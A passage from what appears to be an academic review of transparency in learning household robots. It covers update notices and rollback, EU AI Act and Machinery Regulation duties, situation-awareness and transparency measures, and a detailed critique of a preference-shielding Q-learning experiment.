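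Solomon and colleagues found the most contrasting board with a fixed scoring rule that they had also explained to the participants. The method is harder to apply to a household robot because its maker doesn't know exactly what each household values. A single board can also mislead, since a policy may win by a wide margin there and lose narrowly almost everywhere else. Several comparisons from situations the household often meets would probably be safer than one dramatic example.

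### Announcing, undoing and scheduling changes

A plain announcement that the robot has changed takes little effort and prompts people to look again, but it doesn't show them where to look. Hatherley considers "update cards", which would list changes in a system's performance, training data and known limitations. These would be hard to maintain for a system that changes every other day, and developers often neglect their documentation already. General statistics also may not help with a particular decision. If a card reported a rise in performance from 90% to 95%, the carer would probably become less watchful in the evenings.

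Announcing every change in a robot's estimates would tire people out, so it would be better to notify them only when the robot will act differently in a situation where somebody relies on its old behaviour.

If the maker keeps earlier versions, the household can go back to one. The carer might reasonably prefer the version that failed ten times in the mornings, since she knew when to check. But restoring an old policy doesn't change what the robot learns from. If the medicine robot returns to last week's Q-values while the hall is still quicker, it will soon learn to use the hall again. To prevent that, the resident would have to stop the learning or change the reward. Going back could also remove a safety fix that arrived in the same update as the unwanted change.

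Undoing a single lesson is harder than restoring a whole version. A neural network doesn't store each lesson as a separate entry that can be deleted, and later learning may have built on the unwanted one. In Ayub's experiment, the robot that stored every image could in principle drop a mislabelled cup and retrain on the rest, but the robot that trained only on the current session had no old images to retrain on. When a robot keeps every image, retraining takes longer after each session.

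Designers can also limit when learning happens. Ayub's robot learned only after a participant switched on a teaching mode. When the mode came on, a button turned green and the robot announced it, and at the end the robot asked the person to wait while it learned. People could be sure that the robot would not change between sessions. They still couldn't tell what it had lost in each session, so a fixed time for learning works best with some display of the changes.

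A robot can learn different things on different schedules. Dallas and colleagues describe a design in which the robot adjusts its grip continuously but updates its map of the building only at the end of the day. It would keep making small improvements during the day, and people would know that its routes change only overnight. The robot would repeat a bad route until evening, which is reasonable in a home where people plan around it but not if the route is dangerous. Dallas and colleagues also note that people understand the learning better when its stages are visible, but that visible stages usually demand more work from them.

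Of these remedies, only the side-by-side comparison has direct experimental evidence that it helps people judge a changed policy, and that evidence comes from a game. For the medicine robot, it would make sense to hold route changes until a fixed time, replay a few deliveries that will now go differently, and keep the previous version available for a week or two.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that may show "adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers robots whether or not they keep learning. Its detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use, including any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned in advance. Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased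 outputs from a system that is still learning influence its later inputs. A robot might create such a loop by avoiding a corridor after a few bad trips, because it would then collect no evidence that the corridor had improved.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one, so the provider has a strong reason to decide early how far the robot may change. A plain version of that plan, such as "it may change its route but not its speed near people", would be useful to a household too. However, the instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, and the Act does not count private users as deployers. A care home would be entitled to the instructions, but a resident who bought her own robot would not.

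The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery, which includes some robots, from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 15, but they need not reflect Article 43. The Machinery Regulation has a rule similar to Article 43's, under which a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification. For high-risk systems in products that remain directly under the Act, such as toys and medical devices, the main duties also start on 2 August 2028.

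The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This requirement covers the machine's current policy but not how that policy has changed.

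The regulation also requires two kinds of record. For software that performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and must keep that data for a year. A log of interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must be available for five years after each upload. Both records exist only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives the carer no right to consult them.

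The change that surprised her might not fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes those meant solely for purposes such as convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation. A system that stops the robot from hitting people would qualify as a safety component, but one that learns the quickest way to the bedroom probably would not.

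Trade unionists have criticised the new arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record from which to find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that manufacturers can follow technical standards until 2028, but that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, is milder in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), noting that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them and that the existing safety requirements for machinery still apply. If the forklift counts as self-evolving,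 a record of its braking decisions should exist from January 2027. But part of the criticism stands, because the regulation would entitle an authority to see that record, not the driver.

### Records for investigators and answers for users

People who use a robot and people who investigate its failures need different information. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes information that people receive beforehand from the ability to trace afterwards what a system did. An investigator who asks why the medicine robot failed on 10 November needs the software version, the sensor data and the sequence of decisions. The carer needed one sentence that morning telling her to check the evening deliveries.

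The technical standard IEEE 7001 is structured around the different needs of different groups. While engineers were drafting it, the roboticist Alan Winfield explained in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it would serve users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and wider society. A user should be able to ask a care robot "why did you just do that?" and get an answer they can understand, while accident investigators need something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

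The finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, is voluntary and sets levels from 0 to 5 separately for each group. For ordinary users, level 1 is written information with examples of how the system will behave, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask for an explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. Because each group has its own scale, a robot could score highly for investigators and still explain very little to its users.

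Learning makes levels 1 and 2 unreliable, because the robot's policy can change after the manual is written or the training exercise is held. Level 4 would be more useful to the carer, who could ask on 10 November what the robot will do in a dim hall, though she would first have to suspect that the answer had changed.

A robot's own memory may also suit residents better than accident investigators. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a humanoid that answers questions about its past, such as "Why did the task fail?", while discarding details that its users are unlikely to ask about. This made its memory 45% smaller without making its answers less accurate. When users complained about a forgotten detail, the system revised its rules for what to keep, and its accuracy on a second round of questions rose by 70%. This design works well for a resident who wants to find her keys, but it could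 be a serious problem for an investigator, because a moment that nobody was likely to ask about may turn out to matter. The robot would need to keep a separate log for investigators that isn't affected by what its users tend to ask.

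## How can transparency be measured?

On the morning of 10 November, the carer would have said that she understood the medicine robot well, but she would have been wrong about how it behaved in the evenings. Her feeling that she understood it is called perceived understanding, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Actual understanding is the ability to answer questions about the robot correctly, and they usually measure it with questions that have right answers.

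The choice of measure depends partly on the purpose of the transparency. Walker suggests that if the aim is for people to accept a robot, researchers can use questionnaires or check whether people keep using it. If the aim is to let people change the robot, the measures should include the quality of the resulting behaviour. Feeling that she understands the robot may be enough for the resident to accept it, but she can't tell from that feeling whether shutting the living-room door had the effect she wanted.

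### Pausing the task or asking afterwards

Researchers who study pilots and other operators have two well-known ways to measure situation awareness. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, tests actual understanding. Researchers stop a simulated task at a moment the participant can't predict, hide the displays and ask factual questions. The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. For the medicine robot, they might be "Which room is the robot in?", "Why has it stopped?" and "Which door will it use next?" *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists Endsley's requirements, including that questions should be relevant, clear and easy to mark right or wrong.

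*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 14 earlier reviews, recommends pausing each scenario at least two or three times. The first pause should come no earlier than three minutes in, and each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. People could prepare for the questions if they got the same few at predictable times.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, relies on self-ratings after the task. In its short form, people rate three things from 1 to 7: how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had to give (S), and how well they understood what was going on (U). The score is

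U − (D − S)

Suppose the resident watches a delivery and rates her understanding at 6, the demand at 3 and her supply of attention at 5. Her score is 6 − (3 − 5) = 8. If her grandchildren are running about during the next delivery, she might raise the demand to 6 and change nothing else. Her score then drops to 5, though she may know just as much about the robot, and nobody checks whether her understanding rating was accurate for either delivery.

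*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* (Salmon et al.) traces the difference between SAGAT and SART to the theories behind them. SAGAT follows Endsley's three levels of awareness, while SART follows Taylor's view that situation awareness includes the demands on a person's attention.

### What the two measures predict

*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used the technique as intended. SAGAT scores also predicted how well people and teams performed, except in sport, where physical ability matters a great deal.

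Most of this support comes from two reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique. The reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which reduces the concern about independence. However, critics have warned that selecting results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well a measure predicts performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues did a separate meta-analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (2022), because of doubts that situation awareness captures enough of what drives performance. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance.

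Because the association is only moderate, performance is also a poor substitute for asking people what they know. The carer could have a perfect record of catching missed tablets simply because the robot never missed one.

SART mainly reflects people's confidence in their awareness, and most studies have found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT scores. In one study that collected both factual answers and confidence, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. People may also rate their awareness higher because the task turned out well. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside accuracy, because someone who knows they are unsure about the evening deliveries has a reason to check them.

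Stopping the task is often impractical or unsafe outside a simulator. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, researchers ask one question at a time while the task continues, and record how long the person takes to answer. The daughter could similarly phone the carer and ask where the robot is about to go. But the researchers' method detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and in 6 of 15 studies it harmed performance or affected workload. People can also delay answering until they are less busy, which may make them look better informed than they were.

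### A questionnaire for robots

SAGAT and SART measure awareness of a situation, which may or may not include a robot. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire developed specifically for perceived robot transparency, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). It began as 64 statements about four expected aspects of transparency: legibility, explainability, predictability and "meta-understanding", a person's overall picture of how the robot functions.

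In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture scenarios about a robot on its way to a charging station. They rated every statement from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"). The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. After removing weak and redundant statements, they had 26 statements in three groups instead of the four they had expected.

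| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "The robot's behavior is predictable." |

In the second experiment, 901 people each watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot that behaved more transparently in some videos than in others, and then answered questions in English, German or Italian. A model with three factors fitted the answers better than models with one, two or four, though the fit was weaker in German. People in different language groups also seemed to use the rating scale differently, so a higher average in Germany than in Britain would not necessarily mean that Germans find a robot more transparent. The researchers advise using three separate scores and treating any overall total with caution.

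TOROS is very sensitive to changes in how a robot presents itself. Overall scores for the two videos differed by about two standard deviations, and explainability scores by almost three. In the picture experiment, however, the robot's predictability ratings rose more when the researchers made it better at explaining itself than when they made its behaviour more predictable (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.12 against 0.07).

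The explanations may have helped people foresee what the robot would do, or may only have made it feel more predictable. The experiment can't show which, because nobody asked participants to make predictions that could be checked. The researchers validated TOROS by showing that its scores changed when they changed the robot and correlated with ratings of trust and acceptance. They didn't compare the scores with correct answers, so the carer could have given the medicine robot the highest score for predictability on 10 November.

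None of the 26 statements in TOROS mentions learning, so a high score doesn't show that someone knows how the robot will change. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using TOROS to track people's understanding as they gain experience with a robot, but on its own it would track only how well people feel they understand the robot. They also recommend testing the scale with people who interact with robots directly, since participants in their study saw only pictures or videos.

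TOROS is still useful for comparing how transparent two robots seem, or for checking whether a new display changes how transparent a robot seems. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, presents another questionnaire, which measures both how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need. It could help identify residents who find a robot obscure but don't want to know more.

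### What a legibility rating refers to

Many experiments measure each aspect of transparency with a single question. In their 2023 experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues collected ratings of legibility (why the robot moved as it did), predictability (what it would do next) and expectability, each on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Totally"). Single questions are quick, but the TOROS researchers argue that they miss parts of a complex concept and give unreliable data.

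Legibility is especially hard to compare between studies. For Walker, legible motion reveals the robot's goal, but the 2023 question was about the reason for a movement. In the TOROS paper, legibility initially means understanding what the robot is doing, while the reason belongs to explainability. The final Illegibility factor, however, also covers the robot's objectives and inner processes. *On the Way to a Transparent HRI* (Rossi and Rossi, 2024) uses "legibility" for a robot's actions and "predictability" for its final goal. This use of "predictability" is close to what Walker would call legibility.

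Suppose the medicine robot drives straight down the hall, and its destination isn't obvious until the last moment. A resident who knows that it takes the shortest path could rate it 7 on the 2023 question, because she understands why it moved that way. But the robot would do badly on a test of how early a visitor can identify the right door. Two studies may therefore report opposite results for "legibility" simply because they measured different things.

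Expectability has a different problem because it depends on what the person expected. A carer who expects the robot to fail and sees it fail could rate its expectability 7. If it unexpectedly succeeds, she might rate it 2. A low score can therefore mean that a learning robot has improved, and it doesn't show whether the person's new expectation is any better.

Researchers can turn each of these ratings into a question with a right answer. For legibility, they can stop a video halfway and ask where the robot is going. For predictability, they can ask which way the robot will turn at a junction before it gets there. For expectability, they can ask people to write down what they expect, then compare the answers with what happens. Collecting answers beforehand also avoids hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event predictable once it has happened.

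### Two questions for a learning robot

To test whether people understand a learning robot, researchers need to ask about both its policy and its learning process. They can test understanding of the policy by asking people what the robot will do in a new situation, and understanding of the learning process by asking what it will do after one more correction.

Suppose the medicine robot keeps one Q-value for the hall and one for the living room. Each delivery earns a reward of 10, or 0 if the resident presses a "wrong way" button during the trip. There are no later rewards, the learning rate is 0.5, and exploration is off. On Monday, the values are 8 for the hall and 5 for the living room, so the robot takes the hall. It has no information about the light, and the resident and her daughter have seen it work only by day.

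The policy question is "Which way will the robot go tonight, when the hall is dark?" The right answer is the hall, because the light doesn't affect the robot's choice.

The process question is "By day, the robot takes the hall. If you press the button once on the next trip, which way will it go the time after?" The button produces an error of 0 − 8 = −8. The hall's value falls by half that amount, from 8 to 4. The right answer is the living room, because its value of 5 is now higher.

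| | In the dark | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Hall | Living room |
| Resident's answer | Hall | Hall |
| Daughter's answer | Living room | Living room |

The resident answers the policy question correctly because she has noticed that the robot behaves the same whether the kitchen lamp is on or off. But she gets the process question wrong because she thinks of the robot's route as a habit that will take several corrections to break. Her daughter gets the process question right, having read in the manual that one correction is often enough, but she gets the policy question wrong because she assumes that the robot avoids dark places.

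An overall score would give both women 50% and hide that the resident needs to know how strongly the button affects the robot, while her daughter needs to know what the robot can sense. *Measuring Situation Awareness* similarly advises against combining SAGAT scores across levels of awareness.

The process question includes the robot's current route so that nobody fails it merely because they don't know the policy. The policy question has to describe a situation the person hasn't seen, because otherwise they could answer it from memory.

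With only two possible routes, a person has a 25% chance of guessing both answers correctly. A longer test could have ten questions of each kind. Someone who guessed would then get nine or more of the ten policy questions right only about 1% of the time. Some corrections in the process questions should change the route and others should not, so that nobody can score well by always answering "it will switch". The researchers should also ask how sure people are of each answer. If the daughter is wrong about the dark hall, she is more likely to be caught unprepared at night if she was certain than if she was half-guessing.

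The researchers can find the right answers by running one copy of the robot's software in a simulated dark hall and giving another copy one correction. Using copies prevents the real robot from learning from the test. If the robot uses a neural network, the same correction may have different effects in different training runs, so the researchers would need several copies and could ask people how likely each route is.

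### Why the test needs repeating

On Tuesday, the resident presses the button once in the hall, which lowers that route's value to 4. The robot switches to the living room and makes two deliveries there without a correction. Each earns 10, so the living room's value rises from 5 to 7.5 and then to 8.75.

On Friday, the researchers ask the policy question again, and the right answer is now the living room. They also ask what would happen if the resident pressed the button once during a trip through the living room. The press would lower the room's value to 4.375, still above the hall's 4, so the robot would keep choosing the living room.

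| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Route in the dark | Hall | Living room |
| Effect of one correction | Changes the route | No change of route |

Both answers have changed, although the robot still uses the same learning rule and learning rate. Someone who answered both questions correctly on Monday would get both wrong by giving the same answers on Friday.

Comparing the two tests can also show why a person made mistakes. If the resident's errors on Friday are mostly on questions whose answers have changed, her mental model is probably out of date, and a notice about the changes might be enough. If she makes just as many errors on the other questions, she probably hadn't understood the robot in the first place.

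The Friday test should use new situations of similar difficulty. Critics of SAGAT argue that its questions can act as cues that affect what people recall and consider relevant. Asking about the dark hall on Monday could prompt the resident to watch the robot that night, and her better score on Friday would then be partly due to the test itself.

Even a weekly test would miss a misunderstanding that began and ended between tests. Habibian and colleagues list real-time measurement of people's functional understanding of a learning robot as one of the field's open challenges. Quick estimates of how much a robot has learned, like those Hilpert and colleagues collected after each video clip, would be easier to collect often, but they wouldn't show which route the resident expects the robot to take tonight.

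## Does adapting a robot to its user make it more transparent?

Displays, questions and update notices are meant to make a person's mental model of the robot more accurate. A designer could also change the robot so that it acts as the person would like. This is one form of personalisation, which means adapting a robot's behaviour, or the information it gives, to an individual user. If the medicine robot always took the route the resident wanted, its learning would seldom surprise her, but she might not understand the robot any better.

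### Where the claim comes from

Angelopoulos and colleagues based their 2023 experiment on the premise that personalisation can make a system more transparent, citing a literature review by Wang, Bush-Evans and colleagues (2023), *Transparency in persuasive technology, immersive technology, and online marketing*. Of the 71 articles in the review, 23 concern persuasive technology, such as apps designed to change people's habits, 13 concern immersive technology, such as virtual reality, and 35 concern online marketing. The review mentions robots only in passing, for example in a warning that people know too little about the long-term risks of engaging or persuasive robots.

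The only support for the premise is one sentence in which Wang and colleagues mention a need for "personalization of system transparency" and add that it "could potentially become a solution to the lack of system transparency". They cite no source for this. The sentence before it is about software that motivates employees, and the one after it recommends designing for different groups of users. They later suggest that people might understand a system better if it explained its reasoning and users could correct it. That is plausible, but it relies on explanation and correction, and a robot could personalise its behaviour without either.

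The claim also changed when it was applied to robotics. Wang and colleagues wrote about tailoring transparency, which most naturally means giving each person the information that suits them, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues tailored what the robot does. Angelopoulos and colleagues also became more confident in the claim over the course of their paper. In the introduction they write that transparency "could potentially be increased through personalisation", but when they describe their method, they build on "the knowledge" that it can be.

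Other parts of the review suggest the opposite. Online advertisers use browsing history to personalise what people see, and Wang and colleagues treat this as a reason to tell people more about how companies use their data. They also cite research by Kim and colleagues in which consumers judged the use of their information partly by whether they had reported it themselves or a company had inferred it. GambleAware, a charity that works to prevent gambling harm, funded the review, and much of it concerns protecting people from systems that influence them without their knowledge, which a highly personalised system can still do.

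### Expecting without understanding

A better argument for personalisation than the citation is that users know what they asked the robot to do. Suppose the resident asks the medicine robot to use the hall whenever it can. If the robot follows her request, she knows one cause of its behaviour, so she can predict its route and explain it to a visitor. This makes the robot's policy more transparent to her without her having to read a manual or a display.

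But she would see the same behaviour if the robot had ignored her request and used the hall only because the hall had the higher Q-value. In both cases she could rate the robot 7 out of 7 for behaving as she expected. If a new cabinet then made the hall slightly slower than the living room, a robot that gives priority to her request would stay in the hall, while a robot that follows only its Q-values would switch. Her explanation is right for only one of these robots, and she could not have worked out which one she had from what she saw before the cabinet arrived.

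So the argument does not show that a resident whose robot does what she wanted also knows why it does it. To check whether she knows, a researcher would ask her what the robot will do when her preference conflicts with something else, such as speed or safety. Matching her preference also does little to make the learning process transparent, because if the robot rarely does anything unwelcome, she has few reasons to wonder what it is learning from and few chances to find out.

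### How preference shielding works

Angelopoulos and colleagues personalised their robot by adapting shielding, a safety technique used in reinforcement learning. A shield is a component that checks the learner's actions as it runs and blocks the unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes shielding as a way to guarantee safety both during learning and after deployment. Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the safety check and added a check for the user's preferences. At every step, their robot follows the procedure below.

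1. The learner chooses an action in the usual way, either because it has the highest Q-value or because the robot is exploring.
2. The shield lists the actions that do not lead to an unsafe state.
3. If the learner's choice is not on the list, the shield replaces it with a random action that is. Otherwise the choice stands for now.
4. The shield looks up the one action that the user prefers in this situation. If that action is safe, and its Q-value is at least as high as that of the action currently selected, the shield selects the preferred action instead.
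5. If the selected action differs from the learner's original choice, the robot explains the difference with a contrastive explanation, such as "I went north because if I had gone east ...".
6. The robot carries out the selected action and learns from the reward.

The condition on Q-values in step 4 determines how much the user's preference can affect the robot's choice of moves. Suppose a robot is crossing a grid of squares and the user has asked it to keep to the north. All the moves in the table are safe.

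| Situation | Learner's choice and its Q-value | Q-value of going north | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned yet | East, 0 | 0 | Goes north |
| Exploratory step | South, 1 | 4 | Goes north |
| Choosing the best estimate | East, 6 | 4 | Goes east |

In the first row, the robot has just started, and all its estimates are zero. North ties with east, so the preference settles the choice, though perhaps not for long. If the robot loses 1 point per move and the learning rate is 0.5, going north lowers the estimate for north from 0 to −0.5. The next time the robot is in that square, east is still at 0, so the shield no longer replaces it with north. The robot won't choose north there again until its estimates for the other moves have fallen too.

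In the second row, the robot has learned something about the square but is exploring, and it happens to pick south. North has a higher estimate than south, so the shield sends the robot north. In the third row, the robot is not exploring and picks the action with the highest estimate. North could replace that action only if its estimate were equally high. Its estimate is 2 points lower, so it does not replace the action, and even a gap of 0.01 would have the same result.

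Preferences therefore act mainly during exploration and when the robot's own estimates are tied. They can also act after step 3, when the shield has replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one. Once the robot has stopped exploring, they only break ties. Ties are common on a grid, where two ways round an obstacle are often equally long. A robot that works from camera images would almost never have two exactly equal estimates, so its user might ask for the hall and see hardly any effect.

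The rule can also keep the robot from ever finding a good route. In the second row, suppose that going south leads to a shortcut worth 9 points, but the robot's estimate is still 1. Whenever the robot tries to explore south, the shield sends it north, as long as north is safe and its estimate stays at 4. The estimate for south can change only if the robot goes south, so it stays at 1, and the robot settles for going east at 6. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can restrict exploration and keep a robot from finding the best policy, but they reply that theirs always leaves a workable alternative when the preferred action is not possible. That alternative helps the robot reach its goal, but not find the shortcut.

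A designer could give preferences more influence by letting the robot take a preferred action whose value is slightly below the best, say within half a point. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly use preferences to choose among whole policies. They point out that some policies may be more intuitive or easier for a person to intervene in than others that perform about equally well. They tested their method on artificial preference data, so their results don't show whether people understand the chosen policies better.

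Under the Naples rule, the effect of a user's preference also changes as the robot learns. The robot may follow her request on most trips in the first week and on few in the third, because its estimates have moved apart and it explores less. If she doesn't know the rule, she could easily conclude that the robot has forgotten her request. An explanation would help, but she might not get one. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the robot also explains itself when it cannot follow the preference, but their algorithm (step 5) calls for an explanation only when the shield has changed the learner's choice. In the third row of the table, the shield leaves the choice unchanged, so under the algorithm the robot would go east without explaining why to the user who asked for north.

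### The experiment with 26 people

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested preference shielding at the University of Naples Federico II. Each of the 26 participants placed obstacles and a goal on a grid and gave the robot one of four preferences: go round obstacles clockwise, go round them anti-clockwise, keep to the north, or keep to the south. The robot then learned to reach the goal by moving from square to square. Every participant saw four versions of the robot in random order: ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with explanations, preference shielding, and preference shielding with explanations. Participants stated a preference every time, although the two Q-learning versions without shielding didn't use it.

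The researchers combined the ratings of legibility, predictability and expectability into an overall transparency score. The table gives the p-value for each significant difference between two versions, and a dash where the researchers found none.

| Versions compared | Legibility | Predictability | Expectability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both v. explanations only | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
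| Both v. ordinary learning | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Both v. preferences only | – | – | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Preferences only v. explanations only | 0.017 | – | – | 0.030 |
| Preferences only v. ordinary learning | – | – | – | – |
| Explanations only v. ordinary learning | – | – | – | – |

The version with both preferences and explanations scored higher overall than each of the others. The two bottom rows show the direct tests of preferences alone and explanations alone, and neither produced a significant difference on any measure. The researchers accept that explanations alone did not increase transparency, and say that their results partly support the role of preferences. That support comes from comparing the combined version with the one that only gave explanations.

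Surprisingly, following a preference didn't significantly raise expectability. A person who has just asked a robot to keep north expects it to go north, so this rating should be the easiest for personalisation to improve. Perhaps the shield gave the preference too little influence for people to notice. Adding explanations to preferences also made no significant difference to legibility, which is odd because the legibility question was about the reason for the robot's movements, and an explanation should affect that rating most.

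The experiment may have been too small to detect these effects. The researchers planned for an 85% chance (the experiment's power) of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. By the standard calculation, a comparison between two versions would need about 145 participants to have that chance. With 26 participants, the difference would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations. The lack of a significant result for preferences alone is therefore weak evidence that they have no effect.

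Preferences also changed how fast the robot learned. It accumulated reward faster than ordinary Q-learning with the clockwise and north preferences, and more slowly with the anti-clockwise and south preferences. This is because the shield replaces exploratory steps with preferred ones, so the robot gathers more experience in the preferred direction, which helps only if a good route to the goal lies that way. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that speed isn't the only thing that matters if the aim is transparency. But a robot that learns more slowly also keeps changing for longer, so a badly placed preference could keep the robot hard to predict for longer.

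### Problems with the comparison

The most serious problem is that two of the four robots ignored what participants asked them to do. The robot that used ordinary learning was meant as a neutral baseline, but participants saw it disregard their instruction. The version with explanations alone may have been worse, since it gave its reasons while disregarding the same instruction. Participants rated it less sociable than the robot that ignored them without explanation (p < 0.001). Angelopoulos and colleagues themselves suggest that people felt disregarded and that this lowered their transparency ratings. If so, the largest differences in the table could reflect annoyance at two of the robots as much as better understanding of the others.

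Everyone in the Naples experiment who knew the robot's rule had also picked it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of choosing it. To help separate them, researchers could tell a control group which rule the robot follows, for instance that it keeps north where it can, without asking what they would like. If these participants predict the robot as well as those who chose the rule, the benefit comes from knowing it. If they do worse, choosing the rule has a benefit of its own.

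The two versions that gave explanations may also have given different numbers of them. If the shield triggered the explanations, the version that ignored preferences would have explained only replacements made for safety, while the other would also have explained those made to suit the user's preferences. Angelopoulos and colleagues don't report how many explanations people heard from each version.

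The results were also not corrected for the number of tests. Comparing four versions in pairs takes six tests, and the usual correction for six tests lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008. On the overall score, the version with both preferences and explanations would still beat the two that ignored preferences. Its advantage over preferences alone (p = 0.036) would no longer be significant, and neither would the advantage of preferences alone over explanations alone (p = 0.030). So the claim that the combination beats every other version holds only without this correction. The researchers also compared the versions on perceived safety, comfort, reliability and four other impressions of the robot, which adds another 42 comparisons.

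The formula for the overall score contains a harmless error. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the weights for legibility (0.385), predictability (0.352) and expectability (0.299) as shares of a total, but they add up to 1.036. A participant who gave the robot the maximum rating of 7 on all three questions would therefore get an overall score of 7.25. Dividing the published factor loadings (1.000, 0.913 and 0.777) by their sum gives weights of 0.372, 0.339 and 0.289, which do add up to 1. The published weights are each about 4% too large, so every score is inflated by about 4% and the error should not change which versions differ.

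The conclusion that legibility contributes most to transparency is harder to accept. Its loading is exactly 1.000, the value that software for this kind of analysis often assigns to the first question to set a scale for the others. If that happened here, the figure was fixed in advance and not estimated from the data. Even a properly estimated loading would show only how closely people's answers to the three questions were correlated, not which question best measures whether they understood the robot.

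All the results in the table are also self-ratings, and people who got their way might overrate their understanding. The task was very simple. The robot had four possible moves, and participants could see the whole grid, including the obstacles they had placed. A household robot has to deal with doors, people and cabinets that move, and its user sees only part of what it does.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also conclude that greater transparency leads people to see a robot as safer, more comfortable and more reliable. The version with both ingredients did get higher ratings for safety and comfort than each of the others, but the same change to the robot could have raised these ratings and the transparency ratings directly, without one causing the other. The paper also misreports the p-value for the difference in perceived safety between this version and ordinary learning. It gives p < 0.001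 for z = −3.019, but correctly gives p = 0.003 where the same z value appears for expectability.

*What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025), a journal version published two years later, reports 26 participants and the same main findings. The reported improvement in legibility from preferences is again relative to explanations alone. The two papers count as one experiment.

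### Tailoring the information instead

Two other lines of research come closer to what Wang and colleagues had in mind, because they tailored what the system tells people and left its behaviour unchanged. In the first, Angelopoulos, Imparato and colleagues showed 143 people a video of a robot fetching a drink in a virtual home (*Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction*). The drink was no longer where participants had last seen it on a map. One group heard no explanation. Another heard a plain one, "I have to get the drink" and later "The drink was in the living room". A third heard an explanation fitted to what they believed, which began "I have to take the drink, but it is not in the kitchen".

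People rated the robot as more transparent with either explanation than with none, but the tailored explanation did no better than the plain one. On one measure, predictability after the end of the video, it did worse (p = 0.039). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, though the researchers had predicted that the tailored explanation would do better. A two-sided test gives about 0.08, so the study doesn't establish that tailoring did harm.

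The tailoring was also easy, because everyone had seen the same map and the robot never had to work out what a particular person knew. A carer who had put the drink in the living room, for example, would learn nothing from hearing that it isn't in the kitchen. A fairer test would include people who know different things and check whether the robot tells each person what they don't know.

The second line of research concerns the kind of explanation people get. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, ran two studies with a simulated self-driving car and found that the explanations people preferred were not always the ones that helped them perform best. A system that only gives people what they like can therefore leave them worse informed than they could be. Adapting the explanations to both preference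 and performance improved performance significantly (p < 0.05). This is the best support here for the idea that personalisation aids understanding, but it depends on the system learning both what each person likes and how well they perform.

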